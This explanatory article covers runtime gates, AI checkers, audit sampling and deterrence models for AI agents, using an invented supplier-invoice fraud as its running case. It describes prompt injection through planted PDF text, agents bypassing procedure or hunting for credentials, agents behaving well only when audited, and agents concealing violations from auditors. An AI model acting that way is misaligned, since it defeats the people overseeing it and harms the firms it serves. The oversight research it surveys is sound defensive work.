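# Runtime monitoring and independent auditing of AI agents at work

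## How AI agents act, and what it means to monitor or audit them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. While a chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, an agent can open the invoice, change a record in the accounts and send the money. Companies now let agents run commands, edit files, move data and make payments, often with nobody watching each step, so they need a way to catch harmful steps. Runtime monitoring means checking an agent's behaviour while it works, early enough to block, pause or correct it. Auditing means examining records and controls, usually after the fact, and reporting the findings.

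### From a goal to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what input the model receives, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are well-known harnesses for programming.

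The harness runs a loop. It sends the model the goal, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as look up a supplier or send a payment. Ordinary software carries out the request, the harness adds the result to the text the model has seen so far, and the model produces its next call. The loop continues until the model returns a final message or the harness stops it. The transcript is the record of the run, including its instructions, actions, results and sometimes the model's reasoning.

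The model never accesses the bank account directly. It writes a request, and another program or a person can step in before the software executes it. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) observed in *AEGIS* that most agent software forwards the request with little or no checking.

### One invoice, step by step

In an invented example, a furniture maker gives an agent the goal "process this week's supplier invoices". The agent can read the invoice inbox, search supplier records and purchase orders, change a supplier's bank details, ask a clerk to phone a supplier, schedule payments and write to the finance team. Company procedure allows a change of bank details only after a clerk has confirmed it by calling the number already on file. On Tuesday morning, an invoice for £18,400 arrives from a supplier, Northgate Timber.

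1. At 9:00 the agent opens the email and extracts the amount, the order number and a bank account ending in 7716.
2. It finds Northgate Timber in the supplier records, where the account on file ends in 2093.
3. It matches the amount to a purchase order for oak boards.
4. At 9:02 it should ask for the telephone call. It calls the tool that changes bank details instead, and the record now ends in 7716.
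5. It schedules £18,400 for Friday at 4 p.m.
6. At 9:04 it writes to the finance team: "Northgate invoice matched to its order and scheduled for Friday."

The bank sends the money on Friday. If account 7716 belongs to a fraudster, the company will probably find out weeks later, when the real Northgate asks why nobody has paid it.

In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as a supplier or a manager, often to have payments sent to a new bank account. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, put losses from such fraud at $3 billion for 2025. Commercial invoice agents also exist, though they can be more cautious than the invented one. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product that reads emailed invoices, matches them to suppliers and drafts the purchase invoice, but posts nothing to the accounts without a person's approval.

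The labelling instructions in *StepSafe* (2026) distinguish three moments in a run like Tuesday's: the first action that signals the coming harm, the first action that is itself unsafe, and the first that causes actual harm. In the Northgate run, the first two coincide at 9:02. Scheduling the payment comes closest to the third, although a clerk could still cancel the transfer until Friday afternoon. A check at 9:02 therefore runs more than three days earlier than one that waits for the money to leave.

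### What the final message leaves out

Every word of the agent's 9:04 message is true, but the same message would also have been true if a clerk had made the call and Northgate had confirmed its new account. Someone who reads only the message can't tell whether the call and confirmation took place.

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reviewer who sees only the request, the input and the output cannot distinguish two runs that return the same output for the same request, even if only one of them did something forbidden along the way. The reviewer must score both runs alike, and if either is equally likely to be the bad one, can do no better than chance at picking it out. One of the paper's test cases is a tool that returns a correctly redacted document while also transmitting data it was not allowed to send. The proof covers only identical outputs, and many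 harmful actions do change the output. When they don't, a more capable reviewer with the same information would do no better.

An experiment in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows more clearly how badly this can mislead in practice. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated refund desk with a written procedure and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often, so it was not detecting the faults. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, caught all 200 of these faults and raised no alarm on 100 clean runs. However, it missed most invented promises in the replies,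 so the replies need checking as well as the steps.

Those faults were artificial, but *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined what agents do unprompted, using a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Across three models from 2025, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation of procedure. A language model did most of the grading. The violations include telling a customer the wrong policy, so these figures are not rates of dangerous actions. They still suggest that task completion is a poor basis for judging agents.

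### Four ways to reach the same bad step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and each could explain why an agent would skip the telephone call in the Northgate run.

The agent may be overeager. Its goal is to get invoices paid, and changing the record removes the mismatch that stands in the way. Anthropic's log of real incidents includes similar cases, such as an agent that met a login error and began searching for other credentials to use. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harm by coding agents, offers a usable criterion for overeagerness: nobody asked for the outcome, a careful agent could have finished the task without it, and the outcome violates a normal expectation of safety or context.

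The agent may also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. For example, it might update the wrong record when there are entries for both "Northgate Timber" and "Northgate Timber Supplies".

A third possibility is planted instructions, usually called prompt injection. The PDF might contain a line in white text telling any AI system that the new account is already verified. In ordinary invoice fraud, by contrast, a false account number fools the agent just as it would fool a clerk.

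Finally, the model may divert the payment on purpose because it is pursuing a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each new model for it.

All four end in the same tool call at 9:02. Anthropic concludes that the defence is to block the action, whatever its cause. That holds for a check that runs before the action, but anyone investigating afterwards needs to know the cause, because a clearer instruction may correct overeagerness but will not protect against a poisoned PDF.

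### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often call for "human oversight" of AI without defining it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control. They define control as operational, acting before or during the system's work to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and works by detecting failures, correcting them or creating incentives to avoid them. They call the two together "supervision".

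By this division, a program that refuses the bank change at 9:02 is control, and an audit the following spring is oversight. Runtime monitoring can involve both, because noticing the change is a separate task from stopping it. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent harm only if it is combined with some means of control. An alert that reaches the finance team on Tuesday does little good if no one on the team can cancel a payment. They also concede that the labels depend on where the boundary of the system is drawn. For example, a quality inspector at the end of a production line can count as part of the line or as an outsider watching it.

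The boundary matters more for audits, because the value of a finding depends on who made it. An independent audit is done by people who neither built nor run the agent, and whose findings its operator cannot dictate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors of the companies that build the most capable models also need deep access to non-public information. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so they want continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits.

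### Checks that run by themselves and checks that need someone

Independently of that distinction, checks can be structural or person-dependent. A structural check is built into the system or process and runs whether or not anyone remembers it, while a person-dependent check works only if a particular person pays attention, understands and acts.

Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction between automated and manual controls. *AS 2110*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, gives approvals, reviews and reconciliations as examples of manual controls, and lists unauthorised changes to master files among the risks of computerised accounts. A supplier's bank details are master-file data. The Australian standard, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement*, notes that automated controls may be more reliable because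 people cannot bypass, ignore or override them as easily. It gives the example of a control that fails because the person reviewing an exception report does not understand its purpose or does not act on it.

Structural checks have limits. The same standard notes that somebody can override or disable an automated check. The older British and Irish version, FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 315*, adds that manual controls may suit large or unusual transactions, errors that are hard to define in advance, and monitoring of the automated controls. For example, a rule can require a telephone call, but it takes a person on the phone to notice that "Northgate" sounds wrong.

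### Five designs on the Northgate timeline

A rule gate is software outside the model that allows or refuses an action by fixed, written rules. It acts at 9:02, before the action runs, and could have a rule that bank details can't be changed without a logged call-back. The guarantees such rules can provide are a question for formal theory.

An AI checker is a model that judges another model's actions, before they run or afterwards. The one Anthropic built for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's own prose or the results of its tools, so that the agent's justifications and any text planted in those results can't influence it. At 9:02, a checker like this would see a request to process invoices and then a change of bank details that the user had not mentioned, but it would not see the invoice itself.

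With human approval, the run pauses until someone agrees. It could pause at 9:02 for approval of the bank change, or at any point before Friday at 4 p.m. for approval of the payment. The person may agree without checking properly, which experimenters have measured.

In a review after the fact, a clerk or an AI checker might read the previous week's transcripts on Monday. The money has gone by then, but the company can ask the bank to recall it and can fix the procedure before the next invoice.

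An independent audit comes later still, perhaps the following spring. The auditors sample runs, test whether the gate worked all year, and report what they find.

Most arrangements combine structural controls with judgement. Microsoft's invoice agent cannot exceed the permissions an administrator sets, which is a structural control. It must also stop for approval before it creates a supplier or turns a draft into a purchase invoice. The software enforces that stop, but it cannot guarantee that the person who clicks to approve has read what they are approving. Claude Code's auto mode starts with fixed rules that let low-risk actions through, sends the rest to an AI checker, and hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. An AI checker runs every time, as a rule does, but it can misjudge a case, as a person can.

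### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and coverage

Suppose the furniture maker's rule gate inspects 1,000 tool calls in one month, of which 20 are harmful. It lets 4 of those 20 through, so its miss rate (the share of harmful actions that a check lets through, also called the false-negative rate) is 20%. It also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless calls, so its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is 5%. Making a check stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate.

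Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most alarms can be false. The gate blocked 65 calls, and 49 of them were fine, so about three-quarters of its alarms were false. This share rises as harm becomes rarer, and small tests cannot establish the false-alarm rate precisely. Mohammadi's step-checking model raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of its alarms would be correct.

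Coverage is the share of an agent's possible kinds of action that a check inspects. If the invoice agent can make ten kinds of tool call and the gate inspects eight, coverage is 80%. Gaps can be accidental or deliberate. The gate that Yuan and colleagues built does not inspect calls made outside the software it is attached to, while Anthropic chose to let file edits inside the user's project skip the AI checker to save time. A miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing which actions the testers counted. Suppose 5 more harmful actions went through the two kinds of call that the furniture maker's gate never inspects. The gate would then have missed 9 of 25 harmful actions, or 36%, but a test confined to the inspected calls would still give a miss rate of 20%.

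## Theory of enforcement: what rules outside the model can guarantee

A rule gate can guarantee that a particular action will not happen, which neither a well-trained model nor a careful clerk can do. Such a guarantee always has conditions, and computer security researchers worked out most of them decades before language model agents existed.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource against a record of what that program may do. Anderson required the monitor to run on every attempt, to be tamperproof, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test in full.

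Each condition prevents a different failure that could let the Northgate payment through. A gate on the tool that changes bank details cannot prevent the change if the agent can also write directly to the supplier database. The gate also fails if the agent can edit the file that contains its rules. And if the gate is a huge program, a bug may allow a change that the rules forbid.

None of the conditions concerns the model. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a black box that may attempt anything, and trust the software around it. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of why the agent attempts a forbidden action.

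### What stopping an agent can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only observe a single run and halt it, the only rules it can enforce are safety properties, which have the form "this bad thing never happens". A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and nothing that follows can undo the breach. For example, "no change of bank details without an earlier call-back" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by halting the run just before the agent makes a change without that call-back.

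"Northgate eventually gets its money" is a liveness property, a rule that something good must eventually happen. No record of the run so far can show a breach, because the payment might still go out tomorrow. Halting the agent would only prevent the payment. A 30-day deadline would make a breach detectable, but halting the agent on day 29 still wouldn't send the payment.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gate cannot enforce some other rules because they concern more than one run. Suppose the agent's emails to Northgate must reveal nothing about rival suppliers' prices. An exact test would compare those emails with the ones the agent would have written if the prices had been different, but that second run doesn't exist. A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no emails to suppliers once the agent has opened a rival's price list, but this also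 blocks many harmless emails.

A gate can guarantee that an agent does not take certain actions, but not that it does its job. A gate that refused every request would stop every attack, so any test of a gate also has to measure how many tasks the agent still completes.

### One decision, step by step

At 9:02 on Tuesday, the agent asks to change Northgate's bank details to the account ending in 7716. With a rule gate in place, five things happen.

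1. The harness hands the request to the gate before any software carries it out, and the run waits.
2. The gate gathers context: the supplier and account in the request, the permissions under which the agent is working, and the earlier events of the run.
3. It evaluates the rules against these facts. Here a rule requires a logged call-back, and the log contains none.
4. It allows the request, refuses it or escalates it to a person. A refusal goes back to the agent with the reason, so the agent can ask a clerk to make the call and then try again.
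5. It records the request, the facts, the rule that applied and the decision, which an auditor will need later.

FORGE, the gate that Palumbo and colleagues built, refines steps 2 and 4. In step 2, it waits until its log contains everything that could have influenced the request, because applying even a correct rule to an incomplete history can lead to a wrong decision. In step 4, a refusal under any rule overrides a permission under another, and a preset default applies to requests that no rule covers. In customer-service tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

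A designer must also choose what happens when a gate crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) let the call through, so that programming errors in the gates don't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in an accounts department it would mean that the guarantee holds only as long as the gate never crashes.

### Rules with memory

The simplest rules check each call on its own. "Refuse any payment above £5,000" can be applied using only the request, and it would have stopped the £18,400 for Northgate. But it lets through two payments of £4,900 that together settle a £9,800 bill. An agent could do this without bad intent, since splitting the sum is an obvious next attempt if its goal is to get invoices paid and the gate has just refused £9,800. To prevent this, the gate has to add up what the agent has already paid the same supplier, say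 over the past week.

A rule about recently changed bank details also needs memory. In plain logic, it might read:

```
REFUSE a payment to supplier S, account A, at time T
IF    the account on file for S changed to A at some time T1,
AND   T is less than 30 days after T1,
AND   there is no time T2 before T at which a clerk confirmed
      account A by calling S on the number already on file.
```

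In the Northgate run, the account changed to 7716 at 9:02 and no clerk made a call, so the gate refuses the payment. Planted text in the PDF makes no difference, because the rule depends on the clerk's log entry, not the invoice. The rule works only if the agent cannot write that log entry itself.

The history of the agent's run may not be enough either. If a colleague had changed Northgate's details by hand on Monday, the agent's transcript would not show it. The gate would have to look up the date of the last change in the supplier database.

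### Three systems and what they prove

FORGE stores the history of a run as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point, and an arrow leads from it to every later event it may have influenced. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. Two short rules are enough to track outside influence. The first marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input, and the second marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. Because the second rule applies to its own results, it follows influence over any number of steps. Suppose one agent copied the account number from the email into a note, and a second agent read the note and requested the change. The request would still count as tainted, and a further rule could refuse it unless a clerk had confirmed the account.

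Evaluating Datalog rules always ends and gives one definite answer, so Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that if the rules yield a refusal, the action does not happen. They assume that every relevant action passes through the gate and that the facts reaching the rules are accurate and complete. The first assumption is Anderson's first condition, and researchers have to measure whether it holds in deployed systems. FORGE cannot stop data that an agent's code sends over a raw network connection, for example. It also has no built-in support for time, so anyone writing the 30-day rule would have to handle the dates by hand.

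The first assumption mattered in the tests of FORGE. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, GPT-4o with a simple built-in defence carried out the attacker's goal in 14.1% of attacked runs. With FORGE, the figure fell to 0.2%, not counting attempts that the gate blocked. The attacks that still succeeded used the agent's final text reply, which the gate did not intercept.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. A typical rule lets the agent call one tool only if it has already called another and got a certain result. Agent-C can also look up facts in a database. One rule from the tests, which resembles the Northgate case, allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Without the gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund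 to a customer's PayPal account instead of the original credit card, although its instructions forbade this.

Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and adds the proposed call to the record of the run. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then checks whether the run can still end in compliance. If the solver finds no way for the run to comply, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant run stays compliant after any call Agent-C allows, and that every run that ends normally has complied with the rules.

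Schneider's limit is the reason the guarantee covers only a run that "ends normally". Agent-C also accepts rules about what must follow an action, such as closing a file after opening it. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, the run ends with an error status, but the file stays open. The proofs also assume that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent works. That is a strong assumption in an accounts department, where a clerk might edit Northgate's record between the check and the payment.

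Both systems work best with tools like "change bank details", where the request itself shows what will happen. A request to run a script doesn't show what the script will do, so Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built for agents that use a command line, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network traffic. It records the command's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), uses them to infer actions such as "copy" and "upload", and then either makes the changes permanent or discards them.

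Tether's memory consists of labels that spread from file to file. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report file. When it issues the same upload command, Tether blocks the upload.

The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Sistla and colleagues proved general facts about their rule language, for instance that adding a permissive rule can never cancel a refusal. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests. One is that data labeled "secret" never reaches the model, however long the run, provided the model has seen none at the start.

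These proofs are about "copy" and "upload", and nobody has proved that Tether infers those actions correctly from system calls. Sistla and colleagues tested that step, partly by having another AI agent try to get past the monitor. The attacker succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never after several rounds of fixes. Tether's guarantee also depends on the operating system, the network proxy and other software, all of which the researchers assume works correctly. Tether's policy engine may be small enough to meet Anderson's third condition, but the engine and all this other software together are not.

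On two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Claude Code's AI checker, with its default settings, caught 91.6% of the same harmful runs. Both of Tether's figures probably overstate its performance, because the test included only runs in which Tether can model every action, and Sistla and colleagues refined the policy against runs from the benchmarks. Some false alarms will also be hard to avoid. Seventeen of the 74 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses them.

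### When gates help an agent finish its task

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues reported conditions under which a gate makes an agent more successful. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The booking software in these tasks carries out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. When the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

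Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates, which check whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage update follows the allowance rules, whether a request would change the number of passengers (which the airline never allows), and whether the agent has looked up a record before changing it. The agent attempted 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the gates, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A second experiment, with 15 new runs per task, gave almost the same gain.

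Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other tasks could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain extends almost to zero.

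The cancellation gate was right to block all 161 of the requests it stopped, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. The overall success rate does not reveal the baggage gate's errors. Correct blocks did not always help either. On one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and never found a permitted alternative. On a set of shop tasks, where the software already refuses forbidden requests, the gates did not help, and a bug in them blocked some requests that the agent had already corrected. Reddy and colleagues wrote the airline gates and tested them on the same tasks, so although the second experiment shows that the gain was not due to luck, it does not show that the gain would carry over to new tasks.

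A refusal also gives the agent a second chance and a hint, which alone might explain the gain. *Think Before You Act* (2026) partly tests this with a gate called JevAct, which combines checks in ordinary code with yes/no questions that a separate model answers. With GPT-4.1 on the same airline benchmark, success was 50% without the gate, 57% with the questions alone, 68% with the code checks alone and 72% with both. When the gate flagged every change once, right or wrong, success stayed at 50%. These are single attempts at 50 tasks, so the smaller differences mean little. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, flagging every change once helped as much as the full gate.

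JevAct's results also varied by model and task. The share of airline tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts rose for four models and fell for two. On telecom support tasks, that share rose for all eight models; for Claude Opus 5.5, it went from 74.6% to 82.5%. But one of the telecom checks is meant to stop agents from giving up too early, which has little to do with harmful actions. The gain also did not appear when a different model played the customer.

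Results for usefulness are less favourable in tests built around prompt injection. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. Attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of runs with the gate, compared with 3.1% to 11.1% without it. But agents usually completed fewer ordinary tasks with the gate, as they did with FORGE on AgentDojo. The table shows task success when there was no attack.

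| Source | Test | Agent's model | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline service | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Airline service | Average of three models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Shop service | Average of three models | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 75.5% |
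| Zhang and colleagues | AgentDyn | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% |

The difference probably arises because agents in the airline tests often attempt forbidden changes that would ruin the task, and a refusal gives them a chance to recover. In the prompt-injection benchmarks, an ordinary task without an attack contains little that a gate should stop, so most refusals only hinder the agent. Before installing a gate, a company would therefore want to know how often its agent breaks the rules without being attacked, and whether its existing software already catches these violations.

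### Who writes the rules

The main objection to this approach is that somebody has to write the rules, and much harm depends on what an action means. An agent with permission to edit a program can add a harmful line, and a rule about files and network connections will not distinguish that edit from a good one. Sistla and colleagues estimate that, for this reason, 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other are beyond what any formal monitor can check. Writing rules is also slow. They note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

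One reply is to have a language model compile the rules from a company's existing documents. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy text for the shop tasks, and the rules it wrote matched their handwritten ones on compliance and task success. This is encouraging, but a shop's returns policy is unusually clear. Palumbo and colleagues warn that such a translation isn't guaranteed to be accurate, because the model may drop a clause or invent one. They recommend checking that the rules cover every requirement in the document and that each rule has a basis in it.

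Sistla and colleagues go further and prove properties of the finished policy. This makes human review easier, because a manager can judge a sentence like "secret data never leaves the company" more readily than 24 interacting rules. Such proofs don't help with requirements that nobody thought to state. Even a faithful translation of a policy can allow actions that don't accomplish the task. *Think Before You Act* examined a sample of 260 proposed changes, of which 101 were wrong, and the compiled questions failed to catch 42 of those. The questions covered the company's policy, but these 42 changes failed to do what the customer had asked for.

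A second reply is to let a model establish the facts but not make the decision. In ActGov, a model fills in a fixed form about each request, recording, for example, whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email. Fixed rules, which a solver has checked in advance for gaps and contradictions, then determine the decision. Text in an invoice can no longer influence how the rules are applied, but it can still cause the model to fill in the form incorrectly. If the model records 7716 as an account the user supplied, the rules may approve the change. This would violate one of FORGE's two assumptions, that the facts are accurate, and no proof about the rules can correct inaccurate facts.

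ActGov's rules also worked poorly on a benchmark they weren't developed for. When Zhang and colleagues applied their AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, success fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. Companies that add new tools or take on new kinds of work would have to keep revising their rules, or the gate would refuse most of what the agent tries to do.

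For some harms, a rule can get round the problem of meaning without using a model. Under the call-back rule, a clerk judges whether account 7716 really belongs to Northgate, and the gate only checks that the call is on record. This works only where someone has foreseen the danger and set up a procedure for it. If Northgate invoiced £4,000 for boards it never delivered, with a matching purchase order and its usual bank account, neither the payment limit nor the call-back rule would stop the payment.

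## Theory of auditing: sampling, deterrence and records

A reviewer who compares Northgate's £4,000 invoice with the delivery records can discover that the boards never arrived, even though none of the gate's rules covers that fraud. But the reviewer has to select that payment from a month's work, and few companies can afford to check everything. How much an audit can establish therefore depends first on how the company chooses what to check.

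### The chance of catching something

Suppose a company reviews each action with probability *a*, and a reviewer who looks at a harmful action recognises it with probability *d*. The review then catches any one harmful action with probability *ad* and misses it with probability 1 − *ad*. If the agent takes *m* harmful actions and the chances are independent, the review misses all of them with probability (1 − *ad*)^*m*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

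```
1 − (1 − ad)^m
```

Suppose the furniture maker reviews 2% of the invoice agent's actions, the reviewer never makes a mistake (*d* = 1), and ten actions are harmful. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. To raise it to 95%, the company would have to review about 26% of all actions. If the only harmful action is one large payment to a fraudster, reviewing 2% of actions gives a 2% chance of catching it, and the money has probably gone by the time the reviewer sees the payment.

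Real reviewers make mistakes. In *Priced, not passed* (2026), AI agents audited Brazilian accounting records. In 38% to 42% of episodes, they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting any finding. If the furniture maker's reviewer recognises 60% of harmful actions, the 18% falls to 11%.

The formula assumes independence, which often doesn't hold. If the company samples whole runs and all ten harmful actions are in the same run, the chance of catching any of them drops back to 2%. A reviewer can also make the same mistake repeatedly. A reviewer who examines all ten actions, with a separate 60% chance of recognising each, will almost certainly catch at least one. But if the reviewer either understands this type of fraud or doesn't, with a 60% chance of understanding it, the chance of catching it stays at 60% however often the agent repeats it.

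The same caution applies to combining several kinds of audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of several checks catches a fault as one minus the product of their chances of missing it, so two checks that each catch half the faults would together catch 75%. This holds only if the checks miss faults independently of each other, which is doubtful when both use the same AI model.

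### What a clean sample rules out

If a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below about 1%. An agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a month could therefore still be making about ten faulty ones. This limit comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. At a fault rate *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean actions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*.

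Ruling out a fault rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reviews, assuming the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of faults, a fault rate of up to 1.7% is still possible after 300 clean reviews.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

Most companies would rather review changes to bank details than calendar entries. Suppose that 40 of the invoice agent's 1,000 monthly tool calls are sensitive, such as changes to bank details, and that the company can review about 20 calls a month. It could review each call with a probability of 2%. Or it could review each sensitive call with a probability of 40% and each of the other 960 with a probability of about 0.4%, for the same average number of reviews.

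Weighting helps to the extent that the company has guessed correctly where the harm will be. If eight of ten harmful calls are among the sensitive ones, the weighted sample includes at least one harmful call about 98% of the time, compared with 18% for the uniform sample. But if all ten are among the calls the company considered routine, the weighted sample includes at least one only 4% of the time.

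An auditor can still estimate the overall fault rate from a weighted sample if every action has some chance of selection. The auditor counts each fault as one divided by its chance of selection, so a fault among the sensitive calls counts as 2.5 faults and one among the routine calls counts as 240. The estimate is right on average, but a single fault found among the routine calls can change it greatly. A company that wants to measure the fault rate as well as catch fraud might draw a separate uniform sample for the measurement.

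These estimates all assume that the agent can't tell which actions the auditors will check. In *Blindfold* (2026), Zhu, Zuo and Sun simulated an agent that knew in advance which 20% of its runs would be audited and behaved well in those. It attempted a violation in 79.2% of all runs, but the audit's estimate was zero. Auditing a larger share of runs does not make the estimate valid. The simulation was an extreme case by design. When Zhu and colleagues gave a real model planted instructions to hold back if it saw an audit notice, its violation rate was only 7.5 percentage points lower with the notice than without it.

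The simplest protection is to draw the sample after the agent has acted. On Monday, the furniture maker could choose at random from the previous week's actions, which the agent can no longer change. An agent might still learn a fixed reviewing rule, such as checking only payments above £10,000, and keep its payments below that amount.

### Gans and Holden's model of deterrence

So far we have treated the number of harmful actions as fixed. Economists who study law enforcement assume that it depends on the audits, because people who expect to be caught may not offend. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a large enough penalty lets the authorities inspect rarely. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), Joshua Gans and Richard Holden apply this reasoning to AI agents that can hide what they do.

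The model has two players, a provider and an agent. The provider writes the objective that the agent pursues, sets the size of the penalties and commits to a lottery that decides which checks the agent faces. The agent then chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history. The agent knows the odds of each check and takes whichever action scores best under its objective. Agents come in different types, and the provider wants to deter all of them.

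An invented example shows why more audits can lead to better concealment. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 10 points, and an audit detects an open violation 90% of the time. An agent can spend 1 point of effort on concealment to reduce the chance of detection to 30%. Its expected loss is then 9 points times the audit rate if it violates openly, and 1 point plus 3 points times the audit rate if it conceals the violation. Concealment therefore gives the smaller expected loss once the audit rate exceeds one in six.

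| Audit rate | Expected cost, open | Expected cost, concealed | Agents that still violate | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.3 | Those that gain more than 0.9, openly | 9% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.6 | Those that gain more than 1.6, concealed | 6% |
| 40% | 3.6 | 2.2 | Those that gain more than 2.2, concealed | 12% |

Doubling the audit rate from 10% to 20% deters every agent that would have gained between 0.9 and 1.6 points. Agents that stand to gain more still commit violations but now find it worthwhile to conceal them, so audits catch a smaller share of their violations. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen under general conditions, and that the harm each remaining violator does to others can also rise. So a company whose auditors find fewer violations can't tell from this alone whether its agents are behaving better.

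A larger penalty can make up for rare audits. If an agent would gain 5 points from a violation and the penalty is 10, even auditing everything won't deter it, because it loses only 4 points for a concealed violation. With a penalty of 1,000, an audit rate of 1.4% is enough. An employer can't impose very large penalties on human employees, who have limited wealth and can quit, but a provider can write any number into an agent's training objective. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance whether it faces an audit, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

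Suppose an agent gains 5 points from a violation. If it can give up 1 point to erase all the evidence, it keeps the other 4 whatever the penalty or audit rate. If it can instead give up 1 point to learn whether an audit is coming, it can violate only when none is. It then gains on average as long as the audit rate is below 80%, and a larger penalty makes no difference because the agent never risks being penalized.

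An agent that cannot complete a task legitimately has nothing to lose by cheating if stopping earns no reward and the only penalty for being caught is losing the reward. Gans and Holden recommend giving credit for stopping. For the invoice agent, that would mean counting "I could not confirm this account" as a good result.

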